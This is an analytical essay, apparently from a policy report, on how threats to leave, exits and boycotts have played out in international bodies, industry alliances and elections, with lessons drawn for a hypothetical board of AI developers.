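The 90% of threats that did not end in withdrawal include some that states dropped because the others gave way, so the figure does not show how often members stay after a refusal. Suppose the others conceded in 70 of every 100 cases and 10 states left. Those 10 exits would have followed just 30 refusals, a rate of one in three. If losing a member would do the board 60 units of harm and conceding would do 20, refusing would do 20 on average, the same as conceding. Assuming that nine in ten members stay after a refusal would put the average harm at only 6.

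It is less clear how often threats lead to reform. In 2018, President Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO, and other members sped up increases in defence spending that they had already promised. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that exit alone rarely leads to fundamental change. *Between Crisis and Revival* finds that when regional organisations do change after a threat or an exit, they often become stronger. In a 2026 interview for Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name how organisations adapt to exits as a subject for future research.

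### Members who never threaten

We cannot tell from records of threats and exits how many members wanted to leave but kept quiet because they would lose too much by leaving. Suppose two organisations each have 100 unhappy members. In the first, where members lose a lot by leaving, 20 threaten to leave and 2 do. In the second, where they lose little, 60 threaten and 6 leave. Members fail to carry out 90% of threats in both organisations, so we cannot tell from that figure that the harsher exit terms in the first have stopped 40 members from making a threat.

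*Exit from intergovernmental organizations* reports that statistical models predict many withdrawals that never happen. Some of the states predicted to leave may have stayed because leaving would have harmed them too much, while others may have been less unhappy than the models implied. To separate the two groups, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with different exit terms, or study one before and after it changed its terms.

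A news search also misses threats that members make in private. This gap would probably be larger for an AI board, where a company can tell its rivals over the phone that it is thinking of leaving.

### The dilemma for those who remain

When a member threatens to leave, a concession may keep it in but show the others that threats work. A refusal may discourage the others from making threats, but if the member leaves, both sides lose the benefits of working together. The political scientist Stefanie Walter has studied this dilemma in the case of Brexit. As von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise her work, one exit is more likely to lead to others if the remaining members accommodate the leaver, while a visibly bad exit can persuade those members to stay.

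The right response to a withdrawal may depend on the subject of the dispute. Jurado, León and Walter (2022) argue in *Brexit Dilemmas* that voters generally want their governments to be firm with a departing country where one side's gain is the other's loss, but accept more accommodation where both sides benefit from cooperating. An AI board could similarly refuse a departing developer a refund of its dues or a say over future rules, and still exchange urgent warnings about dangerous models with it.

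Giving way is also a mistake if the member's demand would harm most of the others. The states that remain after an exit usually have more in common. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure from the World Health Organization may have made it easier for the rest to agree on a pandemic treaty. If the developer most opposed to testing left an AI board, the others could likewise agree on stricter tests, but those tests might not cover the departed developer's models.

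They advise organisations to review members' complaints together at regular intervals, rather than answer each demand as it comes. A board that reviewed its rules every year could change a bad one without appearing to reward whoever had threatened to leave, though a member with an urgent grievance might not wait for the next review.

### The American threat to leave the postal union

The United States won a concession this way from the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that regulates international mail. When a parcel goes abroad, the sender's postal service pays the service that delivers it. The Trump administration objected that the rates for small packets favoured countries such as China at America's expense.

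On 17 October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would withdraw from the Universal Postal Union. The union's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates* reports that the US letter offered to stay if members found a solution on the rates. Members could have waited for their regular congress in 2020. But the union's *Q&A on the ballot for a third Extraordinary Congress* warned that losing any member would endanger the idea of the world as a single postal territory, so its council wanted a decision before the notice ran out. In June 2019 members voted by post to hold a special congress that September.

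The United States wanted every country to be free to set its own rates immediately. CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019) reports that the congress rejected this on the first day by 78 votes to 57, with 9 abstentions. The United States, China and a group of European countries then worked out a compromise, according to NALC, the American letter carriers' union. The congress adopted it the next day with no votes against, and the United States withdrew its notice to leave.

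Under the agreement, countries that import more than 75,000 tonnes of mail and parcels could set their own rates from July 2020, and others could do so from January 2021 (Supply Chain Dive, 2019). The agreement also limited how much rates could rise each year, according to the Universal Postal Union's *5 things to know about “Option V”* (2019). The United States therefore got most of what it wanted, but more slowly.

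It helped that the demand was specific, that 57 countries already supported it, and that members could meet it without giving up the organisation's purpose. Leaving would also have hurt the United States, since VOA (2019) quotes a warning that it would mean "a total disruption of services to that country", so both sides had a reason to settle before the deadline. A developer that threatened to leave an AI board unless the board changed how members pay for tests would be in a similar position. If the developer instead demanded an exemption from the tests, the board could not agree without defeating its own purpose.

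### Did Brexit deter other countries?

No other country has followed Britain out of the EU, though many people expected some to after the 2016 referendum. According to The New European's *How Brexit made the EU stronger*, the European Social Survey found that support for leaving fell in every member state that took part. Other events in the same period may also have made membership more attractive, so the survey does not prove that Brexit caused the fall.

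*The Brexit deterrent?*, by Sara Hobolt and colleagues, examined the effect of Brexit more directly. It combined the 2019 European Election Study, a survey of voters, with an experiment in all the remaining member states. Some participants received information about Brexit's economic damage, and others positive information about Britain's sovereignty. The economic information had no statistically significant effect on what people thought of leaving. The sovereignty information made them more optimistic about leaving, and this effect was statistically significant, though not necessarily large.

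*From deterrent to contagion*, an account of a talk by Hobolt, reports survey findings that people who thought Brexit was bad for Britain also thought leaving the EU would be bad for their own country, especially where its economy had close ties with Britain's. But this may just be because people who already liked the EU took a more negative view of Brexit.

These results give limited support to deterrence by example. By 2019 most Europeans had probably heard a lot about Brexit's costs, so one more piece of bad news may have changed few minds. An AI board should not rely on a former member's troubles to keep the others in, and should expect them to notice if that company does well outside. Company executives would also follow the former member's sales and legal costs more closely than most voters follow another country's economy.

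### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its members

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance resembled an industry-run AI board more closely than any treaty organisation does. Banks joined it voluntarily and could leave without losing their licence to operate. It began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme, and its members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025) puts its peak membership at nearly 150 banks, which held more than 40% of the world's banking assets.

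The major departures began soon after Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left in early December, and the other five of the six largest American banks (Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan) had left by 7 January 2025. Four large Canadian banks left later in January, and several Japanese banks left in March.

The alliance's members then voted in April to relax the requirement that they align their financing with a 1.5°C limit on global warming. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) confirms that the new guidance gave banks more flexibility. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August.

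On 27 August the steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance that any bank could use, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN programme's finance initiative. The alliance suspended its work in the meantime. Members approved the change, and the alliance closed on 3 October, about ten months after Goldman Sachs left.

The banking alliance's April concession probably failed because its climate targets were only part of the problem. Easing them could not stop American politicians from attacking banks for belonging to the alliance. The postal union, by contrast, could satisfy the United States by changing the disputed rates.

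### Pressure or imitation

A run of departures can look like a chain exit even if every member is reacting separately to the same outside pressure.

There is strong evidence of outside pressure on the banks. The departures began just after the election, and some American lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust rules (Insurance Journal, 2025). A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its activities in early 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025). Two alliances with different members faltered at about the same time, which suggests a common cause.

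The spread to other countries could reflect imitation, since a Canadian or Swiss bank has less to fear from American politicians than Goldman Sachs does. But many of the foreign banks that left do a lot of business in the United States, so they faced some of the same pressure. The order of departures alone doesn't show how much imitation and political pressure each contributed. Imitation would be easier to recognise if banks with little American business had left soon after their direct competitors.

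Several states may leave an international organisation because one of them left first, or because they share a grievance. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states had left by 2017, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call a virtual domino effect. But several departures from the International Whaling Commission followed its decisions on quotas and its 1982 ban on commercial whaling, and those states seem to have left over a shared grievance rather than because another state had left.

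An example shows why the cause matters. Suppose seven developers form a board, and each gains 10 from every other member's incident reports, or 60 in total. Membership costs them different amounts.

| Developer | Cost of membership | Gain when its turn comes | Does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 60 | Yes |
| B | 55 | 50 | Yes |
| C | 45 | 40 | Yes |
| D | 35 | 30 | Yes |
| E | 25 | 20 | Yes |
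| F | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| G | 5 | 0 | Nobody is left to share with |

At first, only A has a reason to leave, but its exit lowers everyone else's gain to 50, which is no longer enough for B. The board could stop the chain by cutting B's cost to 45, perhaps with cheaper audits. The six remaining members would then all gain more than they pay.

Outside pressure would work differently. If membership cost each of the seven developers 45 and a new legal threat added 20, they would all want to leave at once, whatever the others did. Cheaper audits for B would not help. The board would have to reduce the legal risk, for example by getting government approval for its rules before anyone challenged them.

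### Warning signs a board can monitor

States tend to leave when their preferences diverge from the others', so a board should track how often each member is outvoted to spot some trouble before anyone threatens to leave. One defeat means little, but a developer that has lost most of the important votes for a year may see no point in arguing from inside. On a board of three, a single lasting disagreement is enough to isolate a member.

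A member may also reduce its part in the work while keeping its seat. The United States has delayed its dues to UN bodies and blocked the appointment of judges at the World Trade Organization. A company on an AI board might similarly file incident reports late, delay submitting models for testing, or send junior staff in place of executives. The board should ask about such changes early, because a company may have an innocent reason, such as a shortage of staff.

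Changes in relative strength are harder to interpret for AI laboratories than for states. A laboratory that is falling behind might use its remaining influence to demand concessions, as declining states do. But one that is pulling ahead may want to leave, because it could lose its lead during a testing delay and has less to learn from its rivals' reports. Laboratories can also overtake one another within months, so an annual review might miss the shift.

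The banks' experience suggests watching for outside pressure that affects several members at once, such as a change of government, an antitrust inquiry or a lawsuit over membership. An AI board would be especially exposed because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are all American. After the six American banks left, the banking alliance still had members in many other countries, but SAFA's three founders would all face the same government.

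The number of members would be a poor measure of an AI board's health. Suppose a board has ten members, two of which own 70% of the computing power that the members use to train advanced models. If those two leave, the board keeps 80% of its members but covers only 30% of that computing power. A board should therefore calculate how much of the most advanced development it would still cover if each member left, and decide how large a loss would require it to suspend or revise its rules.

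## When a boycott costs the boycotter

Five conditions go a long way towards explaining whether a boycott wins concessions or only harms the member that stays away:

1. Can the body decide without the absent member?
2. Do its decisions still affect that member?
3. Will the others go ahead?
4. Does the absence damage the body's legitimacy, meaning other people's belief that it has a right to decide?
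5. Can the member come back cheaply?

A boycott harms the boycotter when the other members make decisions without it and it has to accept them. The other members may choose to wait, though, even when they have the right to go ahead.

### The Soviet Union and Korea, 1950

In January 1950 the Soviet Union stopped attending the UN Security Council because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat. The Communists had won the civil war on the mainland the year before, and Moscow wanted them to have the seat. The Soviet representative said he would stay away until the Council excluded the Nationalist delegate, and that his government would treat any decision made with the delegate's participation as illegal. He missed every meeting from 17 January until 1 August.

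North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Security Council passed four resolutions on the war while the Soviet seat was empty. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950* lists the votes.

| Date | Resolution | Main content | Yes | No | Abstaining or not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 82 | Called on North Korea to withdraw | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 27 June | 83 | Recommended that UN members help South Korea | 7 | 1 | 2 |
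| 7 July | 84 | Set up a joint command under the United States | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 July | 85 | Asked the command to organise civilian relief | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The Council had eleven members, and Article 27(3) of the UN Charter required seven yes votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The second and third resolutions received exactly seven. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a record of the Council's early practice, sets out the legal argument that followed. Moscow said the decisions were void because two permanent members, the Soviet Union and what it considered the rightful government of China, had been absent. It also said the resolution of 27 June had only six valid votes, because the Nationalist Chinese representative had cast the seventh.

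Other members replied that an absence is not a no vote, and that the Council usually treated absence like abstention. Between 1946 and 1954 the Council adopted 64 apparently substantive decisions while at least one permanent member abstained, and all five permanent members had accepted the practice. The Council had also made decisions during a Soviet walkout over Iran in 1946. One justification offered at the time was that the Council had no quorum rule.

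The International Court of Justice addressed part of the question 21 years later in *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971), holding that a permanent member's voluntary abstention does not stop the Security Council from adopting a resolution. The case concerned members who were present but abstained, and the Court did not rule on absence. The Korean resolutions therefore rest on the Council's practice and on the fact that nobody managed to undo them.

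The Soviet representative came back on 1 August, when it was his country's turn to preside. He ruled that the Nationalist Chinese representative could not take part, and the Council overruled him. He then vetoed resolutions on 6 and 12 September and 30 November, but he could not veto the four that had passed while he was away. The government in Beijing did not get China's seat until 1971.

The boycott may have hurt Moscow less than the votes suggest. President Truman had ordered American air and naval forces to help South Korea before the Council passed Resolution 83, so a veto would probably not have kept the United States out. But it would have denied the intervention the UN's name and flag, which helped to bring in troops from other countries. In a letter to the Czechoslovak president that August, Stalin claimed that the boycott was meant to let the Americans entangle themselves in Korea.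 He wrote this after the Council had acted, and it may have been an excuse.

### France's empty chair, 1965–66

France used the same tactic fifteen years later, with better results, against the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. Under the Community's treaty, its six members were due to start deciding matters such as grain prices and trade agreements by majority vote on 1 January 1966. President de Gaulle wanted to prevent the change.

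De Gaulle used a dispute over farm subsidies as the occasion for a boycott. France wanted a farm-funding arrangement, but the European Commission had tied it to an independent income for the Community and budget powers for the European Parliament, both of which de Gaulle opposed. Talks broke down on the night of 30 June 1965, and France recalled its representative on 6 July. As van Middelaar (2008) recounts in *Spanning the River*, de Gaulle told his ministers that every session would be invalid while the French chair was empty.

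The other five governments disagreed. They met as the Council on 13 July and declared the meeting valid, arguing that France was breaking the treaty by not sending a representative. They also held 13 of the 17 votes, enough to pass decisions that needed only a weighted majority of 12. But many important decisions still required unanimity until January, and without Belgium the others would have had 11 votes, one too few for a majority.

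Belgium and Luxembourg did not want to proceed without France, and they allowed no decisions at a Council session on 26 July, according to *More than 'honest brokers'* (Deschamps, 2006). Belgian industry depended on the common market, and Brussels stood to lose the Community's institutions if the Community broke up. A senior Luxembourg official feared that without France, Italy and the three smallest members would face an ever-stronger Germany alone. Both governments also had some sympathy with the French complaint because they thought the Commission had mishandled its proposals.

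For the rest of the year the five kept the Community running but made no major decisions, and France approved the routine ones in writing. But in October the five secretly signed a joint declaration that the treaty must not change. They also invited France to a special meeting without the Commission. The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, indicated that a Community of five was possible, though he hoped never to see one.

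The boycott was also hurting de Gaulle at home. Farmers, who made up about a fifth of French voters, feared for their subsidies, and the largest farmers' federation called for a vote against him. He won only 44% in the first round of the presidential election in December, though he had expected to win outright. Before the second round, which he won with 55%, he let the five know that France would accept their invitation.

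The six governments reached the Luxembourg Compromise on 29 January 1966. They agreed that when a decision affected a member's "very important interests", they would try for a reasonable time to find a solution everyone could accept. France stated that in such cases discussion must continue until all agreed. The six recorded that they differed on what should happen if they failed to reach agreement, and they resumed work.

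France had demanded a thorough revision of the treaty and did not get it. Van Middelaar quotes the Dutch foreign minister calling the result a "draw", while de Gaulle told his government that France would remain sovereign. Most textbooks give de Gaulle's version and date two decades of national vetoes from that night. Van Middelaar argues instead that the Compromise let all six enter the majority-voting stage together, when the alternative was a rupture. Either way, France gained an assurance it had lacked in June, and the Commission was weaker. The Commission's president, whom France blamed for the crisis, did not get another term.

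The main difference from 1950 is that most Security Council members were willing to act without Moscow, while two of France's partners could not imagine the Community without France. The parties behind the long walkouts in Northern Ireland had a stronger form of France's advantage, because the law let nobody govern without them. A board of AI developers might behave like the Community. If Google stayed away from SAFA, OpenAI and Anthropic could have enough votes to set a testing standard but still hesitate to set one for the whole industry. They would probably hesitate less if a small developer stayed away.

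### Refusing to sign in Paris

In the AI cases so far, the absent or dissenting government had little to lose because the decisions bound nobody.

About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain attended but did not sign, so this was a refusal to join rather than a boycott. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The US government gave no detailed objection to the text, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his summit speech that too much regulation could kill a growing industry.

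The others published the statement without them. It created no seats or duties. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the refusal would damage Britain's credibility as a leader on safe AI. The loss is hard to measure, but it cannot have been crippling. In December 2026 representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic came to Buckingham Palace for the launch of a set of AI principles, the Associated Press reported. In the same week Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, where other countries may decline Britain's text.

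Returning carried no penalty either. Both countries endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Their refusal in Paris may have encouraged the Indian hosts to write a text both could accept, but the hosts had other reasons to want a broad and undemanding one.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

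The United States attended and voted against the panel, so this was not a boycott either. It lost the vote, and the panel went ahead with two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, among its members. Because they sit as individuals, US opposition left no seat empty.

The vote did not end the panel's dependence on American material. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the panel's first report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. If the developers who own those machines declined to share information, it would affect the panel much more than the no vote in New York did.

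The United States took part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 but sent no senior figure. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and AI that preserves liberty. The European Commission, by contrast, sent the head of its technology department. No binding decisions were at stake, so the United States gave up only some influence over the conversation.

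Other governments may have taken advantage of the American absence. Tanner and colleagues report that several people at an expert meeting later that month saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. They also note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, where President Xi promoted WAICO. Losing influence to other governments is the most plausible way that absence hurts the United States, but the loss so far is small. WAICO's signatories include no Western state and few African ones, and some of the experts thought it was for show.

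The United States can also stay away more easily because it has another forum. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, its own initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals. Few members of an AI board could set up a rival body within a year.

The experts agreed, however, that any international forum would make better progress with the United States engaged. Its absence therefore mainly harms the forum. A member that loses little by staying away has no strong reason to return, and the forum can offer it only a weaker agenda.

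### The G20 in Johannesburg, and South Africa's exclusion

The United States boycotted the G20 summit of major economies in Johannesburg in November 2025. President Trump cited alleged persecution of white South Africans, a claim South Africa's government and many others reject. The G20 has no charter and normally adopts its declarations by consensus. The US government told South Africa beforehand that it opposed presenting any declaration as the group's agreed position without American consent.

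South Africa went ahead, and the leaders adopted a declaration on the first day instead of at the end. It included language on climate change that the Trump administration opposed. The claim of consensus was open to challenge because the United States was absent and Argentina did not endorse the declaration. The declaration is not binding, and the United States has suffered no measurable loss from it.

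South Africa had more to lose. The G20's presidency rotates, and the United States took over days after the summit. Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Florida, and the United States excluded it from the preparatory meetings that began in December 2025. It invited Poland, which it described as taking its rightful place among the largest economies. The G20 has no rule for expelling a member, but a host can keep one out because no rule requires it to admit them all.

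A spokesman for South Africa's president said the country would pause its participation and expected to engage again when Britain took over the presidency. A year's absence might once have meant missing a few meetings about finance. But The National reported in December 2026 that Burnham would outline his plans for AI at the Florida meeting, and a country kept out of that meeting would join the discussion late.

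By itself, the boycott failed to prevent a declaration. But the absent member was about to control the invitations, and it used that power against the host that had proceeded without it. Members deciding whether to proceed without another member will consider how that member could retaliate later. On an AI board with a rotating chair, a developer that had boycotted a meeting could shut out its critics the next year unless the charter gave every member a right to attend.

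### Two campaign groups that resigned

Small members often resign in situations where large ones would boycott, because nobody would change a policy to bring them back. Two digital-rights groups resigned from bodies in which technology companies had most of the influence.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group, belonged to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The two disagreed over Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for browsers to play films protected by digital locks. American law makes it risky to break such locks even for lawful purposes, such as looking for security flaws or adapting a film for blind viewers. EFF proposed that members promise not to use that law against people who broke no other law, and did not insist that the W3C drop the standard.

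The members did not agree on such a promise, and in July 2017 the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the standard without one. EFF then forced the first appeal in the W3C's history. Members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017. EFF resigned the same day in an open letter by the writer Cory Doctorow, who argued that the large companies had refused every compromise because they knew the W3C would go ahead anyway.

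The W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, replied that many people were unhappy with the result, but that the debate had been respectful and long enough and the standard would improve the web for its users. Berners-Lee had argued earlier that films would carry digital locks whatever the W3C did, and that a common standard was safer than separate plug-ins. The standard did not change, and the main browsers were already using it.

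EFF lost its vote and its right to object to later standards. It could still work in other ways, including through its lawsuit against the same American law. The appeal suggests that the vote itself had mattered little, since EFF fell 51 votes short and its own vote made no difference to the outcome. But EFF could demand the appeal only because it was a member, and the appeal put 57 organisations on record against the decision.

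Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, about three years after joining. It said it had learned from other members but had not seen the Partnership change how its member companies behaved or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership, which included companies that sold such technology, had no common position supporting a ban.

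The Partnership continued with roughly a hundred other members. It is not known to have answered the complaints point by point, or to have changed its terms because of them. Access Now lost nothing measurable by leaving, since the Partnership's recommendations were not binding. It gave up very little compared with a state that boycotts the UN Security Council, and so it also put very little pressure on the members who stayed.

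### The cases side by side

In this table, "(J)" marks a judgement that another assessor could reasonably make differently. The other entries follow from the record of votes, signatures and meetings.

| Case | Could the body decide without it? | Did decisions affect it? | Did the others proceed? | Was legitimacy damaged? | Was return cheap? | Result for the absent or dissenting party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
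| Soviet Union, 1950 | Yes (J) | Yes, through its ally (J) | Yes | A little (J) | Yes | Missed four vetoes and did not win its demand |
| France, 1965–66 | Partly (J) | Yes | On routine matters only | Badly (J) | Yes | Won part of its demand |
| US and UK, Paris statement | Yes | No | Yes | Somewhat (J) | Yes | No measurable loss |
| US, vote on UN panel | Yes | No | Yes | A little (J) | Never left | Outvoted |
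| US, Geneva dialogue | Yes | No | Yes | Somewhat (J) | Yes | No measurable loss |
| US, G20 in 2025 | Disputed (J) | Hardly (J) | Yes | Somewhat (J) | Yes | Did not stop the declaration |
| South Africa, G20 in 2026 | Yes (J) | Hardly (J) | Yes | Somewhat (J) | Depends on the next host | Shut out of a year's meetings |
| EFF, W3C | Yes | Yes, through web users (J) | Yes | A little (J) | Probably (J) | Lost its vote; standard unchanged |
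| Access Now, Partnership on AI | Yes | No | Yes | A little (J) | Probably (J) | No known change in policy |

France is the only case where the others held back, and the only one where staying away won something. That fits the third condition, but one success cannot establish it. The cases were also chosen because they are well known or concern AI, so a quiet boycott that ended in a private deal would not appear in a table like this.

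Every entry in the legitimacy column is a judgement, which is a weakness because the condition matters a great deal. An assessor could do better by asking beforehand who has to accept the body's decisions and whether those people would notice the absence. For example, hospitals that buy only SAFA-certified models might stop trusting the certificate if the largest developer rejected it, but they might not know if a civil-society group had left.

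The American cases look painless because, as the second column shows, the bodies' rules did not reach the absent party. The same conduct would have more serious consequences in a body whose rules applied to the absent party anyway. Even then, the consequences may take a long time to arrive, as has been the case so far with Meta's refusal to sign the EU code.

### Election boycotts: the 4% figure

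Political parties have boycotted elections far more often than governments have boycotted international bodies, so election boycotts offer a larger sample. *Threaten but Participate* (Frankel, 2010) examined 171 threatened and actual boycotts of national elections between 1990 and 2009. Roughly 4% of them, or about seven, turned out well for the boycotting party.

Many failed boycotts hurt the boycotters severely. Sunni parties in Iraq stayed out of the January 2005 election and won 5 of 275 seats, which left them with little say over the new constitution. They took part in the December election and won 55. In Venezuela the opposition held 41 seats when it boycotted the 2005 election, and President Chávez's side took every seat in the new parliament.

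The successes fall into two groups. In Bangladesh, Peru and Thailand, the boycott was one part of a larger campaign of strikes or street protests by an opposition with wide public support. In the second group, parliament elected the president and needed a two-thirds quorum, so a minority could block the vote by staying away, as in Oregon's Senate. Moldova's opposition blocked four attempts this way in 2000. But the Communists then won the 2001 parliamentary election and installed their candidate. When a Turkish party used the same tactic in 2007, voters cut it from 178 seats to 112.

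Frankel finds that threatening a boycott works considerably better than carrying one out, though he gives no success rate for threats. Before South Africa's first election open to all races, in 1994, the Zulu-based Inkatha party threatened to boycott, won changes to the ballot and more autonomy for its region, and then took part. Frankel therefore advises parties to threaten a boycott but participate in the end.

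The 4% success rate counts threats that parties later dropped, so the rate for boycotts that took place must be somewhat higher. A more serious problem is selection. Caracas Chronicles' *On Boycotts, Futility, and Playing Checkers while G2 Plays Chess* (2018), a Venezuelan opinion piece, points out that every boycott begins as a threat. Governments willing to compromise do so, and the party takes part. The boycotts that happen are therefore mainly against governments that have already refused, and those are the hardest to move by any means.

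Suppose 100 parties threaten to boycott an election. In 40 cases, the government makes concessions and the party runs. In the other 60, the government refuses and the party boycotts, and 3 of these parties get what they want. The success rate of boycotts is then 5%, but this does not show that the 60 parties chose badly. Judging that would require knowing how many would have gained by running under the rules they objected to. If only two would have, boycotting was the better option, though both were poor.

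Some of Frankel's evidence avoids this problem, because a few parties tried both boycotting and running under the same rules. Jordan's Islamic Action Front boycotted the 1997 election to protest a change in the electoral law and lost much of its influence. It ran in 2003, with the law still in force, and won 17 seats, which made it the largest opposition party. Taking part restored its position in parliament but did not change the law.

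Whether a boycott counts as a failure also depends on how long afterward it is judged. Frankel counts Togo's 2002 boycott among the failures, since the ruling party won 90% of the seats and used them to abolish presidential term limits. The Monkey Cage's *Why did 14 opposition parties just boycott Togo's legislative election* (2019) calls the country's boycotts before 2007 a partial success because the government made that year's parliamentary election more open, though the opposition still did not win a majority.

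A partial boycott may be the worst option. Caracas Chronicles cites the political scientist Andreas Schedler, who found that in regimes that hold contested but unfair elections, full participation and a full boycott both raised the chances of democratic change, while partial boycotts helped the rulers. Similarly, if two of three dissatisfied developers boycott an AI board and the third attends, the majority could point to the third's attendance as proof that everyone had a chance to speak.

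Few studies have asked why some election boycotts work better than others. Uppsala University's *Opting out* project, which runs until the end of 2027, was set up for that reason. Parties also differ from board members because they compete for seats, often against a government that controls the vote count. The Frankel study is therefore better evidence of how boycotts fail than of how often they would fail on an AI board.

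### The case for staying away

*Beyond Abstention*, by van Baalen, Bjarnesen and colleagues, challenges the assumption, made throughout the discussion so far, that a boycott is a way of getting something. It draws on a review of all election boycotts from 1945 to 2024 and accepts that they rarely win concessions or bring democracy. But a boycott can deny a regime legitimacy, reveal how unpopular it is, push political competition into the ruling coalition, or protect opposition leaders and supporters from harm. A party that wanted one of these results may have succeeded even if it won no seats and changed no law.

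The argument applies most easily to a member whose name is more useful to a body than its vote. Suppose an AI safety board has ten developers and one consumer group, and decides by simple majority. The consumer group loses every close question, but the board's website lists it as evidence that the public has a voice. Each year the group stays, it helps customers believe something it knows is false. If it left, it would give up a vote that changes nothing and help correct that false impression.

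Someone who takes part in a decision shares the blame for it, at least in the public's eyes, and may reasonably refuse to take part when the decision is bad enough. A scientist who thought a board was approving dangerous models in return for industry money would not need to expect success before walking out. Resigning is also more convincing than complaining, because the person who resigns gives something up.

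The strongest objection to leaving is that a member may lose more than its vote. A member of a safety board sees incident reports and test results, and can ask questions that an outsider cannot. If the consumer group leaves, a more compliant organisation may take its place, and the board will look as balanced as before. The group may also be unable to explain why it left, if confidentiality rules cover the evidence behind its decision.

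EFF handled this sensibly. It argued its case, offered a compromise, used its right of appeal, and resigned only after the vote, giving its reasons publicly. By then it had gained most of what it could from membership. Access Now's three years inside served a similar purpose, since it could report what it had seen firsthand.

A board can make this choice less stark by letting any member publish a dissent next to a decision. The consumer group could then keep its access to incident reports without seeming to endorse an approval it had opposed. It would still have a reason to leave if the board kept citing its membership as a sign of public support, or if the published dissents made no difference for years. But by then the public would have seen its objections, and the board would find it harder to say that nobody had warned it.
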